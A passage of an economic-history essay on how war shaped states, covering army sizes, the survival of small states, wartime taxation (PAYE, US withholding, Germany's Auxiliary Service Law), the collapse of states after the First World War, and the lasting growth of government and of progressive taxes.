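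Politics also affected the size of armies. Democracies had a larger share of their people in the military, and literacy, a rough proxy for nationalism, was associated with larger armies where the railway network was extensive. France's army in 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's in 1812, although the idea of the nation in arms dated from 1793. The rich and the middle classes could often avoid service until late in the nineteenth century, when states that needed millions of men began to end the exemptions. The spread of universal conscription was correlated with the growth of railways, but the spread of conscription in general was not.

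Mass armies therefore depended on a state of technology that lasted little more than a century. In that period, a great power fighting a major war might need a tenth of its population in uniform, and people could expect something in return. Nothing in the earlier data suggests that war by itself creates such a need, and the decline since 1970 suggests that the need can end without constitutional change.

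### Whether large states outlived small ones

If war selected states through conquest, small states should have died out as armies became more expensive. Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) tests this with maps of every European state from 1100 to 1790. A territory counts as a state if it has a single executive, can tax and is not under foreign occupation. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than present-day Malta.

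Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already existed for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The relationship was much the same before, during and after the Military Revolution. Abramson attributes the survival of small states to trade and towns, because a rich city could hire as many soldiers as a poor kingdom. To separate cause from effect, the study uses chance variations in climate that made some areas better for growing cereals. Towns grew in those areas, and small independent states formed around them.

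This is a serious challenge to the idea that war favored large states, but the method counts a tiny principality and France as one state each. For example, two brothers divided the County of Nassau, in western Germany, in 1255, and the northern half split into three in 1303. These divisions raised the number of states and lowered their typical size, although nobody had won or lost a war.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, reanalyzed the same maps with a measure that gives more weight to large states:

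C = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of Europe's territory that belongs to state i. C is the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, as if a continent divided equally among eleven states had come to be divided among four or five. Over the same period the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

They then matched border changes to 346 wars between states. Large states gained territory faster than small ones, especially in wartime. Prussia grew mainly by war, while France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting. But small states did not lose more territory in war than large ones, which had more to lose. War was also only weakly linked to the death of states. Cederman and colleagues conclude that war helped the great powers expand, but they find little support for a "Darwinian" process that worked only through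 conquest and absorption.

The two studies are compatible, since a few powers can take most of the land while hundreds of small states survive between them. But neither study measures how states were governed, and a state's size is only loosely related to its form. Gennaioli and Voth found that no large state raised high revenue per head. If war favored states that collected taxes efficiently, this could easily be invisible on a map of borders.

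Cederman and colleagues also find that territory became concentrated faster after 1789 than before. Yet great powers were at war in only 40 percent of years in the nineteenth century, compared with 95 percent in the sixteenth. The pace of consolidation evidently depended more on the outcomes of wars than on how often states fought.

Elimination has become rare since then. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) follows states from 1816 and finds that about a quarter died violently, nearly all before the end of the Second World War. States that lay between two rivals were especially vulnerable, because of their location more than their institutions. Fazal attributes the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within months. Stronger countries still overthrow foreign governments,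 but they usually leave the state in place. A badly run state can therefore survive for decades, so selection has to work mainly through copying and reform.

### When a foreign threat divides a country

Whether a threatened state reforms depends on how people at home respond. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, argues that a foreign threat can set off a civil war and leave the state less able to raise revenue. This goes further than the theory of Gennaioli and Voth, in which some rulers gave up because they expected to lose to a foreign enemy.

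In Galindo-Silva's model, a government can lose power to a foreign invader, in a civil war or in an election. The opposition decides whether to rebel, knowing that a rebellion would help the invader. It may rebel anyway, because it could suffer less from a foreign victory than the government would. The government must decide whether to build up its tax system before it knows whether the opposition will rebel.

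A greater foreign danger makes conquest more likely, which discourages investment, but it may also persuade the opposition to support the government, which can then expect to stay in power longer. The government invests more only if the second effect is stronger and institutions are weak enough to let it keep some of the extra revenue for its own side. A government that must share all the extra revenue gains little from a longer stay in office, while a foreign conqueror could still take what it has built.

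Mexico's factions united against one invasion but fought each other during another less than twenty years later. When Spain invaded in July 1829, rival factions suspended their quarrel. Congress gave President Vicente Guerrero extraordinary powers, and in September the government introduced independent Mexico's first national income tax. During the war with the United States from 1846 to 1848, the commander of the reserve army marched on Mexico City to take power instead of going to the border, and rival National Guard units fought each other in the capital in early 1847. The government raised money by mortgaging or selling church property, since few people trusted it with new taxes.

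The broader data are suggestive at best. Between 1946 and 2000, 62 percent of the countries that had a serious dispute with another state also had a civil war, and more than 67 percent of civil wars took place within two years of such a dispute. But a mere display of force counts as a serious dispute, so many countries would have had one around the time of a civil war by coincidence. When Galindo-Silva counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the figure drops to 12 percent. Civil wars can also cause foreign conflicts by drawing in neighbors. The objection still holds against any theory that says danger automatically unites a country.

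### How fast selection and copying work

European states died often enough for selection to be possible. Among those with at least one city between 800 and 1850, the average survived for less than a century, according to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*. Some lasted far less time, such as the Anabaptist republic in Münster, which local nobles and the city's prince-bishop crushed in 1535 after little more than a year. An average life of a century means that about 1 percent of states die each year. If states of the less successful form died at that rate and states of the better form never died, the better form would gain on its rival by about 1 percent a year and, as calculated earlier, would take about 440 years to go from a 10 percent share to 90 percent.

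Anthropological evidence supports a similar conclusion. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how quickly competition between groups could spread a useful custom. They used ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where about 2 to 31 percent of groups died out each generation, depending on the area. They concluded that a single custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

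A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. If 10 percent of the groups without the custom die out every 25 years, and the surviving groups of both kinds expand in proportion to their numbers, the custom takes about 1,040 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of groups. If 20 percent die out, it takes about 490 years. New Guinea villages are very different from states, but the result would be the same for any groups that vanished at these rates. The calculation does not apply to copying, which can spread an institution without destroying any group.

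The best long-run evidence on copying is about technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Most countries get most of their new technology from abroad, and established industries often persuade governments to keep it out. Milner and Solstad theorize that a government is more willing to overrule these industries when it fears falling behind other states, and that this fear is greatest when power is spread among many states.

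One measure of the concentration of power is a score based on each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. The score would be 0 if all states were equal and 1 if a single state had everything. When it falls by one standard deviation, from about 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies per head grows by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26. At the faster rate, use doubles in under thirteen years instead of about seventeen.

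The regressions use more than 80,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the result rests on fewer than 190 distinct scores. Concentration also varied along with trade, ideology and the two world wars. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, which supports the paper's explanation. So does the case of Sweden, where policymakers promoted the country's first railways partly because they were worried about foreign competition. War between states had no clear effect on adoption, while civil war slowed it.

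This suggests that rivalry without fighting can make governments change faster than the elimination of states would. But a railway is much easier to copy than a tax office or a parliament, so the speed at which states copy technology is probably an upper limit on how fast they copy institutions. The large peaks in concentration also came after periods of intense conflict between states. A great war could therefore push governments to copy one another quickly, then reduce the pressure on everyone afterwards by leaving a few states dominant.

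### What averages over centuries hide

England's tax pressure rose tenfold over 280 years, an average of about 0.8 percent a year. Steady growth would produce that average, but so would two centuries of stagnation and a few decades of rapid change. Britain's history after 1688 suggests something closer to rapid change, but data with one figure per half-century cannot distinguish between the two patterns.

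Widely spaced figures, such as one per generation, can also miss a change that reverses. Revolutionary France had 732,000 men under arms in 1794, or 2.7 percent of the population, twice as many men as at any earlier peak. The share fell to 1.7 percent a year later and to 1.4 percent by 1797, which was ordinary for the eighteenth century. Mexico enacted an income tax within about two months of the Spanish landing and abolished it two years later. Both changes were fast, but neither lasted long enough to count as compression.

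Yearly data are more revealing. Onorato and colleagues had an unbroken series for Britain from 1728 to 2000, and they used a method that finds the dates at which a series changes most sharply, without requiring researchers to suggest any. For both the size of the forces and their share of the population, it identified 1914 and 1954. By 1914, railways had been carrying armies to war for more than half a century and had made a British army of millions possible, but Britain did not raise one until it was fighting a world war.

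## How the world wars rebuilt states

As Britain raised an army of millions, it also changed its taxes, factories and labor market. British government spending rose from 8 percent of national income in 1913 to 64 percent in 1916. Russia, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire also tried to mobilize for a long war, and by 1922 all three empires were gone.

A war can create something that ordinary competition would never have produced, so a fast change is not necessarily compression. In 1930 the British statistician Arthur Bowley sorted the changes of the First World War into those that had little to do with it, those it had hastened or delayed, and those that apparently arose from it. He was reluctant to put much in the last group besides the deaths and the destruction. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, are similarly skeptical after comparing the war economies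 of the main powers. Their figures help separate what governments invented during the war from what they already had and enlarged.

### Taxes, munitions and conscription in Britain

The following table shows government spending as a percentage of national income, rounded from Broadberry and Harrison's figures.

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 | 24 | 52 | 64 | 61 | 49 |
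| Germany | 10 | 24 | 44 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| France | 10 | 22 | 46 | 47 | 50 | 54 |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

These figures cover all government spending. *Correlates of Mobilization in the Two World Wars* (Eloranta and Harrison, 2006) counts only military spending and gives a much lower peak for Britain in the First World War, about 27 percent. Britain's peak in the Second World War was still above 50 percent. But the increase was very fast by either measure, because Britain had spent less than 3 percent of its national income on defense in the decades before 1914.

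To pay for part of this, Parliament raised income tax, which Britain had levied continuously since 1842. The standard rate went from 6 percent in 1914 to 30 percent in 1918, according to UK Parliament's *Taxation during the First World War*. Hansard's *Income Tax* gives government estimates that 1.2 million people had incomes above the exemption limit in 1913–14 and 5.3 million in 1918–19. Many of them owed nothing after claiming allowances for children and other dependents, and only about 3 million people were paying by 1920. Inflation caused much of the increase in the number of people above the limit. The government lowered the limit once, from £160 to £130, while prices roughly doubled, so ordinary pay rises carried many skilled workers over it.

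The main new tax was the Excess Profits Duty of 1915, which took half, and later 80 percent, of what a firm earned above its prewar profits. Even this tax built on the existing system, since tax officials could work from the accounts that firms already prepared for income tax.

The Ministry of Munitions was much closer to a real invention. In the spring of 1915 the army ran short of shells, partly because the War Office bought them from a small circle of established arms makers. David Lloyd George took charge of the new ministry that June. By the end of the war it had a staff of about 65,000, ran more than 200 factories of its own and supervised thousands of private ones. It could cap private firms' profits and ban strikes, and until late 1917 a munitions worker needed a certificate from the employer to leave. The British state had long owned dockyards and arsenals, but it had never directed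 private industry on this scale. The government closed the ministry in 1921.

France, Germany and Russia had drafted young men for decades before the First World War, but conscription was new to modern Britain. Britain relied on volunteers for the first year and a half of the war, and about 2.5 million men enlisted. Parliament then drafted single men aged 18 to 40 in January 1916 and married men in May, an example of the copying under threat described earlier. The government left Ireland out because it feared resistance. Parliament extended the draft there in 1918, but opposition was so strong that officials never enforced it.

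Britain mobilized faster in the Second World War than in the First. Parliament passed a conscription law on September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war. Within two years, the country had shifted 38 percent of its national income from civilian to military use. By 1941 the standard rate of income tax was 50 percent and more than 10 million people were paying direct taxes, according to UK Parliament.

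Collecting income tax from millions of wage earners was harder than raising the rate. Jeffrey-Cook (2002) recounts in *The Birth of PAYE* that British employers had deducted the tax from some public salaries since 1803. Officials considered doing the same for ordinary wages during the First World War, but hostility from trade unions stopped them. A scheme introduced in 1940 took the tax on one half-year's wages out of the next half-year's pay. This was hard on workers whose earnings had since fallen, and when someone changed jobs, the deductions stopped until officials found the new employer.

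Pay As You Earn, which started on April 6, 1944, solved these problems by keeping a running total for each worker. Suppose a worker can earn £2 a week free of tax and pays half of anything above that. She earns £4 in one week and £1 in the next. If her employer treats each week separately, she pays £1 in the first week and nothing in the second, although her total earnings of £5 exceed two weeks' allowance by only £1. With a running total, she owes 10 shillings (half a pound) for the two weeks, so her employer refunds the other 10 in the second week. If she changes jobs, she takes a certificate with her totals so far to her new employer.

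The running total was invented during the war, but deduction at source was already 140 years old. About a million employers and 16 million employees had to learn the new system. It brought in £540 million in its first year, £100 million more than the year before. To avoid collecting two years' tax at once, the government forgave manual workers ten-twelfths of what they owed for 1943–44. It had already promised to repay some of the wartime tax increases after the war, though the last of these credits did not fall due until 1973.

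### Mass taxation and government factories in the United States

During the United States' nineteen months in the First World War, federal spending reached 17 percent of national income, and loans to allies added another 5 percent. The Second World War changed the American state far more. By 1943 military spending took close to half of national income, according to Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998). *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces munitions output estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former War Production Board official. At 1944 prices, American output rose from an average of $300 million a year in 1935–39 to $42 billion in 1944, while German output rose from $2.4 billion to $17 billion.

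The federal income tax dated from 1913, but until the Second World War it applied mainly to the well-off. About 4 million Americans owed it in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945, because Congress had lowered the exemptions and wages had risen. Most workers now owed the tax, and the federal government came to depend on tens of millions of people whose income it had not taxed before.

From July 1, 1943, employers had to withhold income tax from wages. Canada had started a similar scheme a few months earlier. Here too, Congress built on existing arrangements. The original income tax law had required some withholding until Congress dropped the requirement in 1917, and employers had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937. They already had payroll records and an account number for most workers in industry. As in Britain, collecting tax as people earned their income would have meant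 that they paid two years' tax in one, so Congress canceled most of one year's bill.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to decide which factories would get scarce materials and what they would make. The next month the board stopped civilian car production. It was modeled on the War Industries Board of 1917–18, but for most of its first year it struggled to control the armed services, which ordered more than industry could supply. In March 1942 army officers warned that the country would have "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns" and new plants standing idle for lack of equipment. The board eventually addressed the problem by rationing steel, copper and aluminum, because almost every weapon required at least one of them.

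Many companies did not want to pay for factories that might have no customers after the war, so the government paid for the plants and private firms ran them. Public ownership on this scale was new. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, federal investment may have raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50 percent. Much of the money came through the Defense Plant Corporation, a branch of an agency that Congress had set up in 1932, during the Depression, to lend to failing banks and railroads.

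The United States is a poor model for other countries because it was far from the fighting and had millions of unemployed workers in 1939. National output grew by 52 percent over the next five years, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, so the government could take a large share of it without making most people poorer. Americans gave up new cars, but their government didn't have to choose between feeding the army and feeding the cities.

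### Germany's bargain over labor

Germany planned to defeat France in six weeks and had made few economic preparations for a longer war. In August 1914 the industrialist Walther Rathenau warned the Prussian War Ministry that a blockade would soon cut off imported materials such as copper and nitrates. The ministry put him in charge of a War Raw Materials Department, which took control of existing stocks and distributed them through companies created for the purpose. The firms that used the materials owned these companies, which could not pay dividends. The department had no peacetime predecessor, but it depended heavily on the managers and trade associations of German industry.

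In August 1916, during the battles of Verdun and the Somme, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the army command. Under the Hindenburg Program, they demanded that industry double its output of ammunition and triple its output of artillery and machine guns by the next spring. The plan soon ran into shortages. In June 1917 Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, complained that half-finished factories stood everywhere and that finished ones had no coal or workers. Helfferich thought munitions output would have been higher if the army had relied on existing factories.

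*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) compares this complaint with the American officers' warning of 1942. Both governments had built too many plants, but only the United States could afford the waste. The German government was also taking a larger share of a shrinking economy. By 1917 Germany's real output was 18 percent below its prewar level, while Britain's was 5 percent above. Together with the spending shares in the table, these changes suggest that real government spending had grown about fivefold in Germany and eightfold in Britain since 1913.

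Workers were the scarcest input, so the army command wanted the power to assign them to jobs. The Auxiliary Service Law of December 5, 1916, made all men aged 17 to 60 outside the armed forces liable for war work and restricted their right to change employers. But the law needed the Reichstag's approval, and the Social Democrats had been the largest party there since 1912. According to *Auxiliary Service Law (December 1916)*, from German History in Documents and Images, the government had to make significant concessions to the unions after a bitter parliamentary struggle.

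EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* notes that every firm with more than 50 employees had to have an elected workers' committee. Boards of employers and workers settled disputes, and they had to accept better pay as a valid reason for leaving a job. Workers could therefore still move to wherever wages were highest, which undermined the main purpose of the law. The article *Hindenburg Programme* says that Hindenburg later called the concessions "positively harmful", and that industrialists who had hoped for a captive workforce were appalled.

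Some of the unions' strength predated the war. Welskopp reports in *Labor (Germany)* that the socialist unions had 2.5 million members in 1913, and that more than 1.2 million workers had collective agreements, especially in the smaller industries of the southwest. But employers' resistance had been growing, and heavy industry refused to deal with unions at all. The war thus extended collective agreements from part of industry to all of it, over the objections of powerful employers who might otherwise have held out for many years. This increased the influence of workers, who had votes in the Reichstag and whose labor the army could not do without.

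Austria-Hungary had given itself similar powers before the war, so it needed no such bargain. Its Law on War Contributions let the authorities force men up to age 50 into industrial work. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, Germany had nothing so rigorous at that stage. But the power to direct workers did little for Austria-Hungary because it could not feed them. It never managed to spend more than a third of its national income on the war, and by 1917–18 the share had fallen to a quarter.

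### Why some states fell

Before 1914 many observers expected a farming country such as Russia to outlast Britain, which imported much of its food. Broadberry and Harrison explain why the reverse happened. The Russian army took young men and horses from the villages, and the country's small industrial sector switched to military goods. Peasants had sold grain mainly to buy cloth and metal tools, which were now scarce. The government then fixed food prices low to save money. Peasants responded by eating more of their harvest, feeding it to their animals or hiding it, which a contemporary called the peasant's "secession from the economic fabric of the nation". The cities went hungry although the country as a whole had enough food.

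British and American farmers, by contrast, received higher prices and grew more. Germany had the further difficulty of needing nitrates for both explosives and fertilizer.

Like German munitions workers, peasants controlled what the state most lacked, in their case grain. But they were scattered over millions of farms and had no organization to negotiate for them, so they could withhold their grain without gaining any say in how the government ran the war. People who control a scarce input can weaken a state without gaining more influence over it.

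Food is only one possible reason some states fell. The next table compares ten of them using Broadberry and Harrison's estimates of output per head in 1990 dollars.

| State | Output per head, 1913 | Side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $4,921 | Won | Government survived, but most of Ireland left in 1922 |
| Germany | $3,648 | Lost | Emperor fell in 1918, state survived |
| France | $3,485 | Won | Republic survived |
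| Italy | $2,564 | Won | State survived, Fascists took power in 1922 |
| Austria-Hungary | $1,986 | Lost | Broke up in 1918 |
| Romania | $1,527 | Won | Monarchy survived and gained territory |
| Bulgaria | $1,527 | Lost | King abdicated, monarchy survived |
| Russia | $1,488 | Left the war | Revolution in 1917, civil war until 1922 |
| Ottoman Empire | $1,100 | Lost | Lost its Arab lands, sultanate ended in 1922 |
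| Serbia | $1,029 | Won | Monarchy survived at the head of a larger state |

(The figure for Serbia also covers Bosnia and Montenegro.)

Wealth does not explain well how these states fared. Germany was slightly richer than France, and Serbia was poorer than Russia. Broadberry and Harrison count Germany among the poorer countries because so many of its workers were in inefficient farming, but an even larger share of French workers farmed. By 1918 French output had fallen 36 percent below its prewar level, twice as far as German output. France could import food by sea and pay for it with British and American loans, while a blockade kept such imports from Germany. Access to food therefore depended on allies and shipping as well as on domestic farming.

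Regime type is not a much better predictor of which governments survived. The emperors who fell had ruled with weak parliaments or none, and the parliamentary governments of Britain, France and Italy outlasted the First World War. But the more liberal Provisional Government that replaced the tsar in March 1917 fell within eight months while trying to continue the same war. France's democracy also fell in the Second World War, although the country was rich. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and the French parliament then voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain.

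Defeat best fits the pattern in the table. All four rulers on the losing side lost their thrones, three of them within weeks of the armistices. Enemy armies had overrun Serbia and most of Romania, yet both states came out larger because their allies won. Russia is the main exception. The tsar fell while the Allies were still fighting, after bread shortages brought crowds into the streets of Petrograd. But even Russia's army had lost a great deal of territory in 1915.

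The wealth of each coalition did much to decide which side won the First World War. Britain, France and Russia started the war with 1.8 times the output of Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States replaced Russia, the ratio was 2.5. Broadberry and Harrison argue that morale and organization mattered less than resources because a side that suffered a setback usually improved both if it had the resources. When German troops broke through the Allied lines in March 1918, many of them were so hungry that they stopped to eat the supplies they found in the trenches. The outcome of the war then did much to decide which rulers survived, however rich or poor their own countries were.

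None of this explains why Germany survived as a state, losing its colonies and about a tenth of its European territory, while Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire lost most or all of their land. Germany kept its ministries and tax offices. The other two empires ruled many peoples, some of whose leaders had foreign backers or were ready to form their own governments. Both empires resemble the divided countries in Gennaioli and Voth's theory, for which expensive war is especially dangerous.

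The collapses differ in how far they sped up an existing trend. The Ottoman Empire had been losing territory for more than a century, and the war hastened that decline. The Bolsheviks' one-party state had no counterpart among the great powers before 1917. Ordinary competition seems unlikely to have produced it a few decades later, so it belongs in Bowley's last group.

### Whether the tax state could survive

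The First World War left Austria with debts that seemed impossible to pay. In *The Crisis of the Tax State*, Schumpeter (1918) asked whether the economic structure of Western states could bear the burden or would have to be replaced. A tax state owns little and funds itself by taxing private income. People at the time discussed three possible futures: the collapse of capitalism, greater economic freedom, and an economy run by administrators. Schumpeter thought the war had exposed a deeper crisis in modern societies rather than caused it.

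The sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid thought a state dependent on taxes could not recover and should acquire its own capital. Schumpeter replied that the crisis was temporary and that a one-time levy on private wealth would reduce the debt enough, as Wagner (2011) describes in *Perpetual Crisis in the Tax State*. Like an oil state, a government that lived on the returns from its own capital would need less cooperation from its people.

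Schumpeter became Austria's finance minister in 1919 but lasted only seven months and never got the levy passed. The government kept printing money, and prices rose out of control until foreign governments guaranteed a loan in 1922. Even so, Austria remained a tax state. Musgrave (1992), in *Schumpeter's Crisis of the Tax State*, concludes that both Schumpeter and Goldscheid underestimated how resilient such states were and how large a budget they could support. The 1940s support this view, because the American and British governments met an even larger emergency by taxing many more people.

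The Soviet government went far beyond Goldscheid's proposal by taking over industry and then, from 1929, forcing peasants into collective farms. Harrison argues that Stalin wanted to prevent a repeat of the food crisis of the First World War. Officials could now take grain without the peasants' consent, before the peasants had fed themselves, and famine killed millions of people in the early 1930s. When Germany invaded in 1941, the army and the war workers ate first and the peasants got what was left. The Soviet Union was poorer than Italy, yet it put about three-fifths of its national income into the war and did not collapse.

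### Testing the pattern with statistics

Because so few states fought in these wars, even careful statistics can support only modest conclusions. Broadberry and Harrison estimate how large a share of its men each country mobilized in the First World War. Rounded, their equation is

m = 0.07 + 0.077y + 0.10t − 0.27d

where m is the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served, y is prewar output per head in thousands of dollars and t is the number of years at war. The last variable, d, is 0 for countries at the front, 1 for Britain and Portugal, and 2 for countries outside Europe and the Near East. Between two front-line states that fought for equally long, a difference of $2,000 in output per head goes with a difference of about 15 percentage points in the share of men who served.

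The equation accounts for 91 percent of the variation among the 19 cases, which leads Broadberry and Harrison to conclude that there is hardly any room for explanations based on national institutions. That conclusion goes too far, because a state that collapses stops fighting, so the number of years at war is partly a result of successful mobilization. Rich countries also tended to have better tax offices, deeper credit markets and more democratic governments. When Eloranta and Harrison tested income and institutions separately, they found that neither did much to explain how many soldiers a country raised. Both helped to explain how much money it could direct to the war, and richer countries could direct more because they had better institutions.

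Harrison's comparison of how fast governments increased their war spending has a similar weakness. Across 14 cases from the two wars, distance from the fighting, prewar income and which war it was explain 43 percent of the variation. Adding a variable for command economies raises the figure to 82 percent, but the only such economy in the sample is the Soviet Union in the Second World War. A variable that applies to a single case will fit that case perfectly, whatever the true reason for the result. The Soviet success might have come from central planning, collective farms, the size of the country, American aid or fear of a German victory.

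The cases are also not independent. American loans helped finance the British and French war efforts, and the blockade that protected Britain's supplies kept food from Germany. The governments of 1939 had also studied the mistakes of 1914. If Britain introduced conscription at once in the second war because it had waited too long in the first, the two wars are not separate tests of the same theory.

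The case histories show that a government can multiply its spending several times within three years. They suggest that this is easiest when the government already has a tax system, employers' records and trusted lenders before the crisis begins. They cannot show how often such an attempt would succeed, or whether the same changes would have happened without a war.

The world wars also belong to an unusual period. Broadberry and Harrison doubt that states could have put half of their income into war before 1914, when most people were too poor and there were too few officials. After 1945, nuclear weapons allowed any rich or large country to acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars. Governments in the world wars needed nearly everyone's labor and taxes because their weapons took so many people to make and use.

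## What lasted after the wars, and what citizens gained

In 1920, two years after the armistice, British central and local government together still spent about 26 percent of national income, twice their prewar share. The world wars count as compression only if changes like this lasted beyond the emergency and would otherwise have taken much longer. Such changes don't necessarily give people more influence, because a government can keep its wartime taxes without giving taxpayers more say. Researchers have tested for lasting effects on the size of government, taxes on the rich and the right to vote.

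### Whether governments stayed larger

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman studied British public spending from 1890 to 1955 in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They noticed that spending stayed on a plateau until each world war raised it to a higher one. In quiet times, they argued, the taxes voters will tolerate limit spending, even if politicians want to spend more. A war pushes taxes far above that limit and people get used to them, so the government can keep some of the extra revenue afterwards and spend it on civilian purposes. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

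Robert Higgs made a similar argument about the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet in which government grows during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. Higgs was at least as interested in the government's powers as in its budget. In March 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war against Germany. This kind of ratchet would not show up in spending data, because an unused law costs almost nothing.

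Spending was already rising before the wars, so higher spending afterwards does not prove that a war caused the rise. A researcher has to estimate what spending would have been without the war. The table shows two such estimates for Britain, based on estimates from Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht's *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000). All figures are percentages of national output.

| Year | Britain | Britain if the 1870–1913 trend had continued | Straight line from 1870 to 1980 | Sweden |
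|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 1913 | 13 | 13 | 23 | 10 |
| 1920 | 26 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| 1937 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 17 |
| 1960 | 32 | 16 | 37 | 31 |
| 1980 | 43 | 18 | 43 | 60 |

Britain's spending in 1937 was twice what the prewar trend predicts, which is a large ratchet if that trend is the right comparison. Spending that year was exactly on the straight line from 1870 to 1980, but that line is ten points too high in 1913 and includes later growth that a ratchet might explain.

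Sweden, which stayed out of both wars, is a better guide than either line. Its government hardly grew between 1913 and 1920, while Britain's doubled. By 1960 the two were almost the same size, and by 1980 Sweden's was much larger. The First World War seems to have given Britain a size of government that a peaceful country reached a few decades later, which is consistent with compression. One neutral country is weak evidence, however, and the wars affected Sweden too. It introduced temporary defense taxes during both wars and then made them permanent (Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté, 2021, *Income Taxes and Redistribution in the Early Twentieth Century*).

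By the mid-1920s, Britain was collecting far more tax than before the First World War, but much of the increase went to interest on the national debt rather than to new public services. Interest rose from about 1 percent of national income before the war to about 7 percent.

Statistical tests try to separate these effects. A simple one fits the equation

g = a + bt + cW + dP

where g is government's share of the economy, t is the year, W is 1 in war years and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 in every year after the war. The trend is b, the temporary rise is c, and a positive d is a ratchet. Karen Rasler and William Thompson used a more elaborate test of this kind in *War Making and State Making* (1985). They found that the largest wars left permanent increases in the spending and taxes of several great powers, while the effects of smaller wars usually faded.

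Other researchers credit longer trends. Randall Holcombe concluded in 1993 that ratchets explain little of the growth of American federal spending. In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (2011), Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson tested the theory that government takes a larger share of the economy as countries get richer. They found this true in Britain and Sweden only from about 1860 to the mid-1970s. That period includes both world wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of war from that of wealth. The evidence for a jump after 1914 is good in Britain, but it does not support a general law that every crisis enlarges the state.

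### Why the rich paid more

Before 1914 no country had a top income tax rate above 10 percent, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. During or just after the First World War, some of the countries that had raised mass armies had top rates above 70 percent.

Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) compares top tax rates in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. After allowing for permanent differences between countries and changes common to all of them, it estimates that mobilizing for a mass war added about 17 percentage points to the top income tax rate. The estimate is 15 points when the analysis controls for each country's previous rate instead of permanent differences. Giving all men the vote did not raise the top rate in either version. Juliana Londoño Vélez also credits mass war over democracy, though partly with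 Scheve and Stasavage's data, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

A lack of tax officials might explain why democracy alone had so little effect, since income taxes are hard to collect. Scheve and Stasavage therefore repeated the analysis for inheritance taxes, which need much less administration, and the results were similar.

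Scheve and Stasavage's *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* attributes the wartime increase in taxes on the rich to people's sense of fairness. Governments conscripted labor but not capital, and owners of capital often profited from war orders. The British Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Even people who normally thought everyone should pay the same rate could accept this argument, because a higher tax on the rich would offset an unequal burden elsewhere. Conservative parties had to make concessions to remain electable.

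Events in Canada fit this explanation. The government at first relied on volunteers and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and loans. As late as April 1917, the finance minister rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

Taxes rose more for the rich than for other people. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce estimates from 1943 of the percentage of income that people at different income levels paid in all British taxes combined.

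| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| £1,000 | 5 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| £10,000 | 8 | 43 | 39 | 68 |
| £50,000 | 8 | 51 | 57 | 91 |

In 1913 a very rich person paid a slightly larger share of their income in tax than a poor one. By 1918 the share was five times as large, and nearly twenty years of peace did not reverse the change. For people on £1,000 a year, who were comfortable but not rich, much of the increase was reversed.

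The countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, which Scheve and Stasavage cite as evidence that governments didn't tax the rich simply to get money they needed. Tchaouchev (2025) tests this explanation more directly in *The Costs of War* by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt but some of which lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales.

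Between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each additional percentage point in the local death rate. A three-point rise would have given them another 91 seats across the seven general elections, or about 13 in each. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes. The effect was strongest among Conservatives, who had the most reason to worry about losing voters to the left.

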